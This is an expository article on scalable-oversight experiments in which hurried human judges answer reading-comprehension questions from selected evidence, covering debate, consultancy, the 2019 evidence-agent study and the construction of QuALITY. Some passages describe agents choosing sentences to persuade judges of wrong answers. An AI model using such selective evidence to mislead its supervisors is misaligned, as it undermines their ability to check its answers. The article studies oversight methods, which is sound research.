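# Time-limited judging of reading-comprehension answers from selected evidence passages

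## The experiment and how its results are measured

Time-limited judging is an experimental task in which a person decides which answer to a question about a text is correct, without having time to read the whole text. A typical trial uses a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. One such story follows a space pilot named Si Pond, and the question is what shows his humility. There are two possible answers: he did not realise that people in a fashionable bar would see him as a celebrity, or he behaved quaintly at the banquet where he received a gold watch. The judge, meaning the person who picks an answer, can read the question and both answers at leisure. The story appears only once the judge starts a 90-second timer. When the timer runs out the story vanishes, and the judge has 30 more seconds to settle on an answer. (The first answer is the correct one.)

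Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, ran trials of this kind with 194 online workers. Some trials provided the story alone. Others also provided a few short snippets for each answer, chosen by writers who had read the whole story. Such snippets are selected evidence, meaning that someone other than the judge has picked them and copied them word for word from the full text. How much they help depends a good deal on what they are compared with.

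### Why researchers test supervision with stories

Most interest in this task comes from people who study how to supervise AI systems. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their output, which are useful only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check. Parrish and colleagues point out that an answer can be hard to check because the material requires expert knowledge or because it is long. Limiting the time a judge has to read a story recreates the problem of length. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, estimate that a 5,000-word story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A judge with 90 seconds therefore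 has at most a tenth of the time needed to read it.

To test whether an aid helps people check answers, an experimenter has to know which answers are right. This is a problem when the aid is meant for answers that nobody can check. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 "sandwiching" proposal gets around this by using tasks that experts can do but the participants cannot. The participants work with an AI model and without help from the experts, who only grade the final result. Bowman and colleagues simplified the scheme by using multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key, which replaced the experts.

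Reading comprehension suits this experiment because careful readers with no time limit can establish the right answer beforehand, and anyone who hasn't read the story is a non-expert. If the story is fiction, the judge also cannot know the answer from elsewhere. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for the probability that an answer was right before showing them any evidence, and in 91% of cases it was between 45% and 55%. The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that most of the later experiments also use.

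There is also a practical reason to show judges plain evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

The experiment only partly matches real supervision, though. A judge given half an hour would understand the Si Pond story, but that much extra time does little for someone checking a proof that is beyond them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that better access to information is only one of the ways in which a future model may be stronger than its supervisor.

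### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Researchers have shown judges selected evidence in three ways. These are easy to confuse because reports of all three tend to give their results as a change in accuracy.

In the evidence-only condition, the judge never sees the full text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) replaced short exam passages with a few sentences picked by evidence agents, which are programs that look for the sentences most likely to convince a judge of one assigned answer. The natural baseline is a judge who sees no text, and the gain over that baseline measures how informative the sentences are. A judge with the whole passage has the same sentences and all the others, so one should expect the evidence-only judge to do worse by comparison, and a good result is a small loss.

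In the Si Pond case, the judge has both the snippets and the story on screen for 90 seconds. Clicking a snippet scrolls the story to that passage and highlights it. The baseline is a judge who has the story for the same 90 seconds but no snippets, so the snippets have to improve on what that judge can find alone by skimming and searching. A snippet that a quick keyword search would have found adds almost nothing, even if it settles the question.

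In a debate, two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers and quote from it to a judge who cannot see the text. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues let their debaters show up to 250 characters of verified quotation per turn, so each round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The judge reads these quotations as part of an argument for an answer. If judges do better than they would with the question alone, the improvement therefore comes from the quotations and arguments together. Any advantage of debate over consultancy is between two formats that both supply quotations. The design is still used with language models as judges (judge models). *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes debates on QuALITY in which the judge model sees only the transcript.

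These differences in baseline affect the results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate can beat consultancy when the passage is hidden, but that its advantage weakens when the passage is visible. They infer that some of the gain comes from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests, as only a plausible explanation, that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. One good quotation can help a judge with no text much more than a judge who can read the story, so a ten-point gain is arguably more impressive when the story is available.

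### Raw and corrected retention

For the evidence-only condition, the usual question is how much accuracy survives when most of the text goes. Let A_F be the judge's accuracy with the full text, A_E the accuracy with selected evidence, and A_0 the accuracy with the question and answer options only. This last figure is the question-only baseline. Then:

raw retention = A_E / A_F

corrected retention = (A_E − A_0) / (A_F − A_0)

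Suppose, as an invented example, that judges get 90% right with the full text, 80% with selected evidence and 50% with the question alone. Raw retention is 80/90, or 89%. Corrected retention counts only the gain over the question alone, which is 40 points for the full text and 30 for the evidence, so it is 30/40, or 75%. If the evidence were worthless and judges who saw it stayed at 50%, raw retention would still be 56%, but corrected retention would be zero.

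The question-only baseline has to be measured by having people answer the questions without the text, because it can be much higher than chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing. On RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school pupils with four options per question, chance is 25%, but Perez and colleagues found that people who saw no passage were right 52.5% of the time. General knowledge helps, and some wrong options are less believable than others. Using 25% as the baseline in the invented example would give 55/65, or 85%, which is ten points too high.

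Papers nonetheless tend to give raw retention in the abstract or summary table. Perez and colleagues report raw retention when they write that humans kept 90% of their accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) also reports raw retention in its finding that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of a judge model's recall, the share of real errors it found.

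Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that the correction can reverse a ranking. They had two language models answer questions with none, half or all of the relevant material. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6%, 78.0% and 92.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 44.6%, 81.2% and 94.8%. With half the material, raw retention is 84% for Llama and 86% for Haiku, but corrected retention is 76% for Llama and 73% for Haiku. Haiku leads on the raw measure because it could answer more questions without any material. Both models fell to about 20% when the material was irrelevant, which is worse than having none. Corrected retention is then negative, as it should be, while raw retention would still be 22%.

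The corrected formula is similar to the "performance gap recovered", a measure defined by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on the labels of weak ones. It divides the strong model's improvement over its weak supervisor by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. A score of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and one means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Khan and colleagues applied the measure to reading comprehension, using a judge who sees only the question as the floor and a judge who has the full text as the ceiling. Corrected retention uses the same floor and ceiling to score a judge who sees selected evidence. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still gives the formula for performance gap recovered in its original form.

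These fractions become unreliable when floor and ceiling are close together. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves some cells of its results table blank because the weak model scored above the supposed ceiling, in one case by 0.894 to 0.891. On a set of maths problems in the same table, the scores were 0.116 and 0.126, so a change of half a percentage point in accuracy moves the fraction by 0.5. The same problem affects small experiments with human judges. If 100 questions get one judgment each, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points. That error amounts to 10 points of corrected retention when floor and ceiling are 40 points apart, and 40 points when they are 10 points apart.

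### The share of the gap closed

Neither retention formula suits the time-limited condition, because its judges start from more than the question. The useful comparison there runs from brief access without evidence up to untimed reading:

share of the gap closed = (brief access with evidence − brief access alone) / (untimed reading − brief access alone)

Suppose judges get 60% right when they have 90 seconds with the story, 70% when they also have snippets, and 90% when they have no time limit. The snippets add 10 points out of a possible 30, so they close a third of the gap. Dividing 70 by 90 instead would give 78%, but most of that would come from the judges' own searching.

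The ceiling in this formula is the accuracy of untimed reading, which has to come from another study because all of Parrish and colleagues' conditions were timed. The obvious candidate is Pang and colleagues' human accuracy of 93.5% on QuALITY (89.1% on its harder half), but they used four answer options and took the majority vote of three readers. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a majority-vote ceiling can be well above what one judge could reach alone.

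A ceiling taken from another study may also be too low. Khan and colleagues measured 60% accuracy for people with only the question and 88% after debate. For people with the full text, they used the 89% reported by Pang and colleagues. By these figures, debate recovers 28 of the 29 points between having only the question and having the full text, or 97%. But Khan and colleagues call 89% a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. If the true ceiling on those questions is 100%, debate recovers 70%.

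### Answer options and reading time

Accuracy on two-option questions cannot be compared directly with accuracy on four-option questions. Blind guessing gets 50% with two options and 25% with four, so a score of 70% is 20 points above chance with two options and 45 points above with four. One could try to convert between the two scores by assuming that a judge either knows the answer or picks an option at random. A judge who scores 70% would then know 40% of the answers with two options and 60% with four.

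But judges favor some options over others when they guess, and experimenters choose which options to drop. Parrish and colleagues cut QuALITY's four options to two by keeping the correct answer and a distractor (a wrong option chosen to look plausible) that had either fooled most hurried readers or struck most careful readers as the best of the wrong answers. Removing the other two options doesn't help a judge who would have dismissed them anyway. It does give a judge who searches the story for keywords fewer words to look for. Parrish and colleagues suggest that this may have made the task substantially easier, though they are not convinced that it explains their results. The size of the effect is unknown, so two-option and four-option scores can't be converted into each other.

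Reducing the number of sentences a judge reads does not reduce judging time by the same proportion. Perez and colleagues report that people could answer from about 20% of the sentences in a passage. Suppose a judge spends one minute on the question and its options and two minutes on the passage. Cutting the passage to a fifth reduces the total from 180 seconds to 84, a saving of a little over half rather than 80%. This assumes that sentences taken out of context read as quickly as sentences in order, and it leaves out the work of choosing them. In the time-limited condition, judging time can even fall when the amount of text rises. Parrish and colleagues' snippets gave the judge more to read on the page, yet the median time after starting the timer fell from 69 seconds to 54.

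## 2019: Answering short exam questions from a few chosen sentences

The shortest texts in this research come from school exams. Perez and colleagues tested the evidence-only condition on exam passages of about 18 sentences and dialogues of about 12, after a program had removed roughly four-fifths of each text. Short texts make the experiment cheap to run properly, although readers don't need help with a text that takes a minute or two to read. Workers from the same website can also answer with the full text and with no text, so the ceiling and the question-only baseline don't have to come from another study.

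### Two sets of exam questions

RACE, the set of English exams for Chinese pupils, contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, according to *EMBRACE* (2023), a later analysis of the dataset. Human experts wrote all the questions. About 29% of the questions come from middle-school exams for ages 12 to 15, and the rest from high-school exams for ages 15 to 18. The passages are formal prose, such as news articles and stories. *RACE* (2017), the paper that introduced the collection, describes it as the first large dataset built from exams that measure how well people read. (Perez and colleagues give its size as 100,000 passages, but that is roughly the number of questions.)

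DREAM also comes from exams for Chinese learners of English, but its texts are conversations and its questions have three options. The dataset has 6,444 dialogues and 10,197 questions (*DREAM*, 2019). For 84% of the questions, the answer isn't a phrase in the dialogue, and 85% require reasoning beyond a single sentence. This should make DREAM a hard test for a method that shows the judge only two or three sentences.

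The experiment needs questions like these because an evidence agent has to find support for whichever answer it is assigned, including a wrong one. Teachers wrote the wrong options in both datasets to be plausible, so the passage usually contains something that seems to support them. Perez and colleagues also ran a trial on SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a phrase from the passage, but the agents could persuade the judge model only of the correct answer. For example, if a question asks when something happened and the passage mentions only one date, no other answer is plausible.

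### How an evidence agent picks a sentence

The method starts with a judge model, which reads a text and a question and gives each answer option a probability. Perez and colleagues trained their judge models on exam questions with known answers. They then assigned one evidence agent to every option, so a RACE question has four agents and a DREAM question has three. An agent works as follows:

1. It gives the judge model the question, the options and one sentence from the passage, and records the probability of its own assigned answer.
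2. It does the same with every other sentence in the passage.
3. It keeps the sentence that produced the highest probability.
4. If it needs more evidence, it goes through the passage again, this time adding each sentence in turn to the ones it has already kept.

If the agent for answer i has already chosen the set of sentences E, it next chooses the sentence s that maximizes P(i | E + s, question, options).

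This is a greedy search, which takes the biggest immediate gain at each step and never goes back. It is much faster than trying every combination. An 18-sentence passage has 816 possible sets of three sentences, while the greedy search needs at most 54 checks to arrive at one. However, it can miss two sentences that are convincing only together, such as one that introduces a character and another that says what "she" did. This doesn't affect the tests with people, because each agent picked only one sentence in those, and the search tries every possible single sentence.

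Perez and colleagues used judge models of very different ability. The simplest only compare words. TF-IDF scores an answer by how many words it shares with the text, giving rare words more weight. Another type uses fastText, which represents words as lists of numbers so that related words also count as similar. An agent that relies on either type picks the sentence most similar to its answer or, in one version, to the question and answer together. The more capable judges are two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018. Given the full passage, the word-matching models answered 30 to 33% of RACE questions correctly, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller BERT model answered 65% correctly and the larger one 69%.

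An agent that follows the four steps above is called a search agent. Perez and colleagues also built three kinds of learned agent, which are BERT models that predict, without running the judge model, how a sentence would affect it. The first predicts which sentence a search agent would choose, the second predicts the probability that the judge model would give the answer after reading a sentence, and the third predicts the change in that probability. Training them requires the judge model's outputs but no answer key.

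The search agent picks the sentence that most raises the judge model's probability for the agent's answer, even if the sentence does so through a quirk of the model. For example, one RACE question asks what the Yueyang Tower was once called, and the correct answer is South Tower. The search agents for "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower" both found sentences that persuaded the judge model, although neither sentence gives any reason to think the tower had that name. Perez and colleagues suggest that a learned agent, which must predict what the search agent can look up, is less likely to pick such sentences because it cannot easily predict the quirks that make them work.

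Agents can also work alone or compete. An agent working alone ignores what the others choose. In what Perez and colleagues call a free-for-all, every agent adds a sentence to a shared pool at the same time, and in each later round the agents take the whole pool into account. An agent could then answer a rival's sentence with a better one. The main test with people used a free-for-all, but each agent contributed only one sentence. There was no second round, so no agent could respond to another. The pool contained exactly the sentences that the agents would have picked alone, minus any duplicates. (A round-robin version, in which agents compete in pairs over several turns, appears only in the paper's tests of judge models on longer and harder texts.)

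### A question about fires

One of the paper's examples shows why combining the agents' choices helps. A RACE passage describes fire as both a friend and an enemy of mankind, and the pupil must complete the sentence "Many big fires are caused..." with "by cigarette", "by their own", "by dry grass" or "by people's carelessness".

The last option is correct, and the passage states it almost word for word: "Many big fires are caused by carelessness." The passage also says that a broken bottle lying on dry grass or a lighted cigarette thrown from a car or train can start a fire, and that wet hay sometimes starts burning by itself. An agent looking for support for a wrong option therefore has several statements to choose from.

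The agent for each option found a sentence that led a judge model to choose that option. Perez and colleagues report that people reacted the same way. They chose the answer an agent's sentence was meant to support when they saw only that sentence, but chose carelessness when they saw all four sentences together.

A judge who has read only the true but misleading sentence that a cigarette can start a fire has no reason to reject "by cigarette". When the judge also reads the sentence about carelessness, throwing a lighted cigarette out of a train looks like an example of carelessness rather than a competing answer.

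The example is also easy. The decisive sentence repeats five words of the question in the same order, so anyone searching the passage for the question's wording would have found it without an agent.

### One sentence for one answer

To measure how persuasive a single sentence is, Perez and colleagues took 100 test questions from each dataset and had every agent pick one sentence for each option, right or wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw the question, the options and the chosen sentence. Five people answered for each combination of question and option, giving 2,000 answers per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. For comparison, three annotators also picked sentences by hand.

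The workers came from mainly English-speaking countries and had to do well on a few sample questions first. They earned $15.48 an hour on average and received a bonus if they were more accurate than the average worker.

The results show how often people chose the answer that the sentence was supposed to support. A high figure is good if that answer is right, but means that the sentence misled people if the answer is wrong.

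| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence) | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Learned agent predicting the answer's probability | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |
| Search agent, smaller BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Search agent, larger BERT | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
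| Search agent, fastText | 74.2% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 24.5% |
| Human annotators | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |

The most persuasive agent on RACE was the learned one that predicts the answer's probability. People shown its sentence chose the answer it supported 74.6% of the time when that answer was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. Perez and colleagues conclude that all their agents support right answers more easily than wrong ones.

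However, about five-sixths of that difference, measured in percentage points, existed before anyone saw a sentence. With only the question and options, people chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time, a gap of 36.7 points. The agent's sentence widened the gap to 43.5 points but reduced the ratio between the two rates from more than three to one to 2.4 to one.

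How much more a well-chosen RACE sentence helps right answers than wrong ones depends on the scale. Adding the sentence raised the share of people choosing a right answer by 22 percentage points and a wrong answer by 15. In relative terms, wrong answers gained more, because people chose them almost twice as often as before, while right answers rose by about two-fifths. The odds, meaning the chance that people choose an answer divided by the chance that they don't, were multiplied by 2.7 for a right answer and 2.4 for a wrong one, so on this scale the sentence helped a wrong answer nearly as much as a right one. Odds are arguably the fairest scale here, since an answer that starts at 52.5% has less room to rise than one that starts at 15.8%.

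The results on DREAM are more encouraging. The most persuasive agent overall was the search agent with the larger BERT model. Its sentences raised the share of people choosing an answer by 36 percentage points when the answer was right and by only 10 when it was wrong. The odds of choosing the answer rose by a factor of 5.0 for right answers and 1.6 for wrong ones. Only a little over a third of the final gap between right and wrong answers existed before people saw any evidence. People chose wrong answers less often with the fastText agent's sentence (24.5% of the time) than without it (28.4%).

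Perez and colleagues don't explain why the datasets differ in this way. One possible reason is that the wrong options in RACE often reuse real details from the passage, as in the question about fires, so there is a sentence to quote for each of them. Another is that the wording of RACE options gives more clues to the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks which statement about deserts is not true, and one option claims that there aren't any living things in deserts. A judge model correctly chose that option whatever sentence it received. Sweeping statements with words like "all" or "never" are often false, and a person can spot them without reading the passage.

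The agents chose sentences about as persuasive as those the human annotators chose. On RACE, counting right and wrong answers together, people shown the best agent's sentence picked the answer it was meant to support 42.0% of the time, compared with 41.6% for an annotator's sentence. If people who have read the whole passage can't find a more persuasive sentence, a better program probably can't find one that is much more persuasive.

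*DREAM* states that 85% of its questions require reasoning beyond a single sentence, yet annotators shown one hand-picked sentence chose the right answer 84.9% of the time. This is probably because proving an answer takes more evidence than choosing it from three options. A sentence that makes one option somewhat more likely may be enough when the other two already look doubtful. In these trials, someone had also picked the sentence to support the right answer, which is help a real judge would lack.

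A sentence that persuades a model is often much less persuasive to people. On DREAM, when a search agent picked sentences to persuade the larger BERT model, that model chose the agent's answer 81% of the time. People who read the agent's sentences chose its answer 52% of the time. In one dialogue about life 50 years from now, the agents found a sentence for each of the three possible answers that made the model more than 99% confident in that answer. Only one of the three could be correct, so the model's confidence was a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

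Perez and colleagues also split the RACE results by school level. People chose the learned agent's answer 44.3% of the time on middle-school questions and 41.0% on high-school questions. For sentences picked by annotators, the figures were 46.4% and 39.5%. These percentages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether selected evidence helps less on harder questions. The lower high-school figures could mean that helpful sentences helped less, or that people were better at resisting misleading ones. With 100 questions in total, the differences are also small enough to be chance.

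### One sentence for every answer

A sentence picked for the right answer can help the judge only if someone already knows which answer is right. The pooled test avoids this problem by having every agent contribute one sentence for its own option and showing the judge all of them in passage order. Because this treats the options equally, it would work the same way on a question whose answer nobody knew.

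Perez and colleagues again used 100 questions from each dataset and collected five answers to each. On RACE, people who read an average of 3.3 sentences were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for people who read the full passage of 18.2 sentences. On DREAM, 2.4 sentences gave 83.8%, and the full 12.2 sentences gave 93.0%. Question-only accuracy was 52.5% and 43.3%. (The pools contain fewer sentences than there are options because two agents sometimes chose the same one.)

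Raw retention is 89% on RACE and 90% on DREAM, hence the paper's 90%, but corrected retention is lower:

RACE: (73.2 − 52.5) / (82.3 − 52.5) = 20.7 / 29.8 = 69%

DREAM: (83.8 − 43.3) / (93.0 − 43.3) = 40.5 / 49.7 = 81%

People kept roughly 70 to 80% of the benefit of reading the full passage while seeing less than a fifth of the sentences on RACE and about a fifth on DREAM, which is still a good result. The two datasets look almost the same on raw retention, but guessing well accounts for more of the score on RACE, and the selected sentences there preserved less of what the passage added.

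The best argument for pooling is that adding sentences chosen to support wrong answers did very little harm to people's accuracy. With the learned agent that predicts the answer's probability, people were right 74.6% of the time on RACE when they saw only its sentence for the right answer, and 71.6% when they also saw its sentences for the wrong answers. With the search agent that uses the smaller BERT model, the figures on DREAM were 82.5% and 83.8%. Judges who saw the whole pool therefore did almost as well as judges whose helper knew the right answer in advance.

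The learned agent that predicts the change in probability did less well, falling from 73.2% to 65.7% on RACE. More persuasive agents also did not always make people more accurate. On DREAM, the larger BERT model selected more persuasive sentences overall than the smaller one, but people who saw its pooled sentences were right only 75.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the smaller model. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's agent being better at supporting wrong answers and worse at supporting right ones in the single-sentence test.

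That explanation fits those two agents but not the rest. If it held generally, the agents with the biggest difference between right and wrong answers in the single-sentence test would produce the best pools. On DREAM, the fastText agent had the biggest difference, 51 points, and its pool gave 77.3%. The learned agent that predicts the change in probability had a difference of 42.5 points, but its pool gave 81.5%. On RACE, a TF-IDF agent that matches the question and answer together had the second-biggest difference but one of the worst pools, at 66.1%. How persuasive an agent's sentences are individually is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are together. One possible reason is that if all four agents search for the words of the same question, they may keep choosing the same sentence, which leaves the judge with less to read.

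### How much of the result is due to the agents

At least on RACE, the paper's comparisons don't strongly support the idea that short evidence works because agents are trained to persuade a model, though its 90% figure suggests this.

| What people saw | RACE accuracy | RACE corrected retention | DREAM accuracy | DREAM corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
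| Sentences from the best agent on that dataset | 73.2% | 69% | 83.8% | 81% |
| Sentences picked by people | 73.5% | 70% | 82.3% | 78% |
| Average result of all eight agents | 69.8% | 58% | 77.8% | 69% |
| Sentences most similar to the question (fastText) | 69.7% | 58% | 79.1% | 72% |
| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 31% | 68.5% | 51% |
| No passage | 52.5% | 0% | 43.3% | 0% |

Two agents tied for first place on RACE with 73.2%, and both only match words. One uses TF-IDF and the other fastText to pick the sentence that most resembles its answer. As judge models, these two methods barely beat guessing, yet their sentences helped people slightly more than those from the larger BERT model (72.4%) or the best learned agent (71.6%). An agent evidently doesn't have to understand a passage to find useful sentences in it. On DREAM, however, Perez and colleagues found that the best agent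 was a search agent that used BERT, and the best learned agent came second with 81.5%.

Even assigning an agent to each answer may not matter much. On RACE, searching with only the question, not the answer options, scored 69.2% with TF-IDF and 69.7% with fastText. The best agents scored only 3.5 points higher. On DREAM, the best question-only search scored 79.1%, and the best agent scored 4.7 points higher. By the paper's raw measure, searching for sentences similar to the question keeps about 85% of full-passage accuracy on both datasets.

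These small leads also call for caution because the paper tested eight agents and quoted whichever did best on each dataset. No agent came first on both, so someone who had to choose one in advance for both datasets could not have obtained both headline figures. The search agent with the smaller BERT model, which came first on DREAM, scored 69.9% on RACE, a corrected retention of 58%. The fastText agent tied for first on RACE but scored 77.3% on DREAM, a corrected retention of 68%. The average of the eight agents is no better than the fastText search with the question alone, and on DREAM it is slightly worse.

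Some of the differences between agents must be due to chance, because each result rests on 100 questions. Five people answered every question, but their answers to the same question are not independent tests. The standard error for the RACE result is between about 2.0 points, if the five people answered independently, and 4.4 points, if they always agreed. For the DREAM result, the same range is about 1.6 to 3.7 points.

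Picking the highest of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If eight agents were equally good and each score had an independent error of 4 points, the top score would be nearly 6 points above the average. The paper's top score was 3.4 points above the average on RACE and 6.0 on DREAM. The agents faced the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the effect of luck is probably smaller than this calculation suggests. Still, a lead of 3.5 or 4.7 points over a plain search is weak evidence that the agents are better.

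Some of the findings are large enough to hold despite these objections. People did better with sentences chosen by any of the eight agents than with the passage's opening sentences, by an average of 8 points on RACE and 9 on DREAM, so the relevance of the sentences clearly matters. With the best pools, they did better than with no passage by 21 points on RACE and 41 on DREAM. The experiment gives good evidence that a few relevant sentences can replace most of a short exam text, but much weaker evidence that persuading a judge model is a better way to find them than looking for similar words.

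The full-text scores used as the ceiling may also be too low. Workers who read the full RACE passage were right 82.3% of the time, but the original dataset paper reported a ceiling of 94.5% for adults. For DREAM the two figures are 93.0% and 98.6%. Workers on a website for small paid tasks may not have read 18 sentences very carefully, which would make the selected sentences look better by comparison than they should. Using the original ceilings would reduce corrected retention to 49% on RACE and 73% on DREAM. Those figures are probably too low, because they compare careful readers of the full text with ordinary workers who saw the selected sentences, and more careful workers might have done better with those sentences too.

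Perez and colleagues set no time limit and report no reading times, so it is unknown how much time the shorter texts saved. They mention speed only to say that they discarded answers from workers who took just a few seconds per question, much less than the others. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so workers had no extra reason to finish quickly.

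## 2021: Long stories and questions that 45 seconds of searching does not answer

A person checking an answer about an 18-sentence exam passage can simply read the passage, but the texts in QuALITY, the question set used in most of the later experiments, take far longer to read. Pang and colleagues built QuALITY to test language models, most of which could then process only a few hundred words at a time. They also measured how well people answer the questions with 45 seconds per question and with no time limit. The two figures are far apart, as they must be for selected evidence to help a hurried judge.

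The set contains 381 texts. Three-quarters are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science fiction. The rest are articles from *Slate* magazine and other non-fiction. The average length is 5,159 tokens, compared with 322 for a RACE passage. Punctuation marks count as tokens here, so the word count is lower. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 4,115 words for the part of the set it used.

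An older collection, NarrativeQA, has much longer texts, but crowdworkers wrote its questions from summaries of well-known books and films. Its answers are free text, which is hard to score fairly. The people who wrote QuALITY's questions read the text itself. The questions are multiple-choice, so an experimenter can score a judge by checking each choice against an answer key.

### Paying writers to defeat hurried readers

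Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each wrote ten questions with four options, which gave 20 questions per text before any checks.

Writers earned $12.50 per text and a bonus of $1.20 for each question that met three conditions. Most careful readers had to agree with the writer's answer, most had to rate the question answerable and unambiguous, and most hurried readers had to get it wrong. On average, 4.2 questions out of ten earned the bonus, and bonuses made up almost 30% of a writer's pay. Between rounds, writers learned which of their wrong options careful readers had found most tempting.

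The usual way to collect difficult questions is to reward writers for fooling a language model. In 2021, models did so badly on these texts that fooling one would have been little evidence that a question was hard, so QuALITY's writers earned money for questions that people with little time got wrong. This is part of why such judges do badly on QuALITY, and it affects how far the results carry over to other material. On questions that nobody designed this way, a quick search of the text may work much better, in which case selected evidence would add less.

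### Speed validation

Speed validation is the test that decided whether a question had defeated hurried readers. The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 45 of 148 applicants passed a reading test to qualify. Each question went to five of them, and a trial ran as follows:

1. The reader sees the question and its four options without the text, for as long as they like.
2. They press a button, which makes the text appear and starts the clock.
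3. For 40 seconds they can skim the text or search it for keywords with the browser's search function. They can answer at any point.
4. The text disappears, and they have 5 more seconds to choose an option.
5. If they still haven't chosen, the page moves on and the blank counts as a wrong answer.

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read about 170 words, or 4% of an average text, in 40 seconds. Whether they answer correctly therefore depends almost entirely on finding the right 170 words.

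Readers received $2.25 for ten questions and another 20 cents for each correct answer. One of the ten was a catch question, written to be answerable with a single search, such as who spoke a particular line. Readers got 83.8% of these right, so their low scores elsewhere weren't due to a lack of effort.

People who had 45 seconds to search the story answered 48.2% of the writers' questions correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, but it is unclear how much of the other 23 points came from the text, because Pang and colleagues did not test people on the questions without it. The best model got 43.3% of the test questions right without any text.

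### Readers with no time limit

The same group of workers also answered the questions without a time limit. They had the text and all 20 questions on one page and took about 50 to 60 minutes. Each text had three readers, or five if its questions were for evaluating models rather than training them. The answer key is the majority vote of these readers and the writer. Pang and colleagues dropped a question if no answer had a majority or if most readers called it ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

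A question counts as HARD if it passed these checks and at least three of its five hurried readers got it wrong. By this definition, 3,360 questions (49.9%) are HARD and the rest are EASY. HARD questions make up 55% of those about Gutenberg stories, 40% of those about *Slate* articles and 26% of those about the remaining non-fiction.

To estimate human accuracy, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions about 20 texts. These readers' votes had not been used to set the answer key. Their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time overall, 89.1% on HARD questions and 97.0% on EASY ones.

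A single reader is the fairer comparison for a single judge. Individual untimed readers agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time during the main data collection. That figure is somewhat inflated because each reader's own vote helped set the key. If three readers with that accuracy made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, well above the 93.5% that the new readers achieved. Untimed readers therefore probably tend to get the same questions wrong, and adding more readers would not remove those errors.

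### A HARD question and an EASY one

One HARD question asks how a woman called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The correct answer is that she is sorry she didn't watch the whole advertisement before reacting. The other options are that she thinks it's a last chance to bond with her father, that its glorification of the military upsets her, and that its token use of a Mexican family frustrates her.

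Searching for "Chevrolet" should lead straight to the advertisement. But the correct option implies that Sara later regretted her first reaction, so a reader who stops at that reaction could easily choose one of the two complaints. To rule them out, the reader has to know that she changed her mind.

An EASY question asks what a character called Russell fears most. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer) and living forever. The question concerns one trait of one named character, so searching for his name or for "afraid" may well turn up a sentence that answers it.

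Matching words alone is not enough, however. Pang and colleagues found that always picking the option with the largest share of its words in the text was right only 26.6% of the time. The wrong options use the text's vocabulary about as much as the right ones do.

### What the HARD label measures

The label reflects how five particular people answered with 45 seconds each, and timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the readers probably developed new ways of searching. They also removed workers with low scores between rounds, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. The questions are unlikely to have become easier, since writers had feedback and a bonus to encourage harder ones.

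A question's label therefore depends partly on when it was tested. In the first round, each hurried reader has a 39.5% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, so at least three out of five will fail, making the question HARD, 69% of the time. In the last round, each reader has a 58.4% chance, and the same question is labeled HARD only 35% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true effect is smaller, but some of the early HARD questions would have been labeled EASY a few rounds later.

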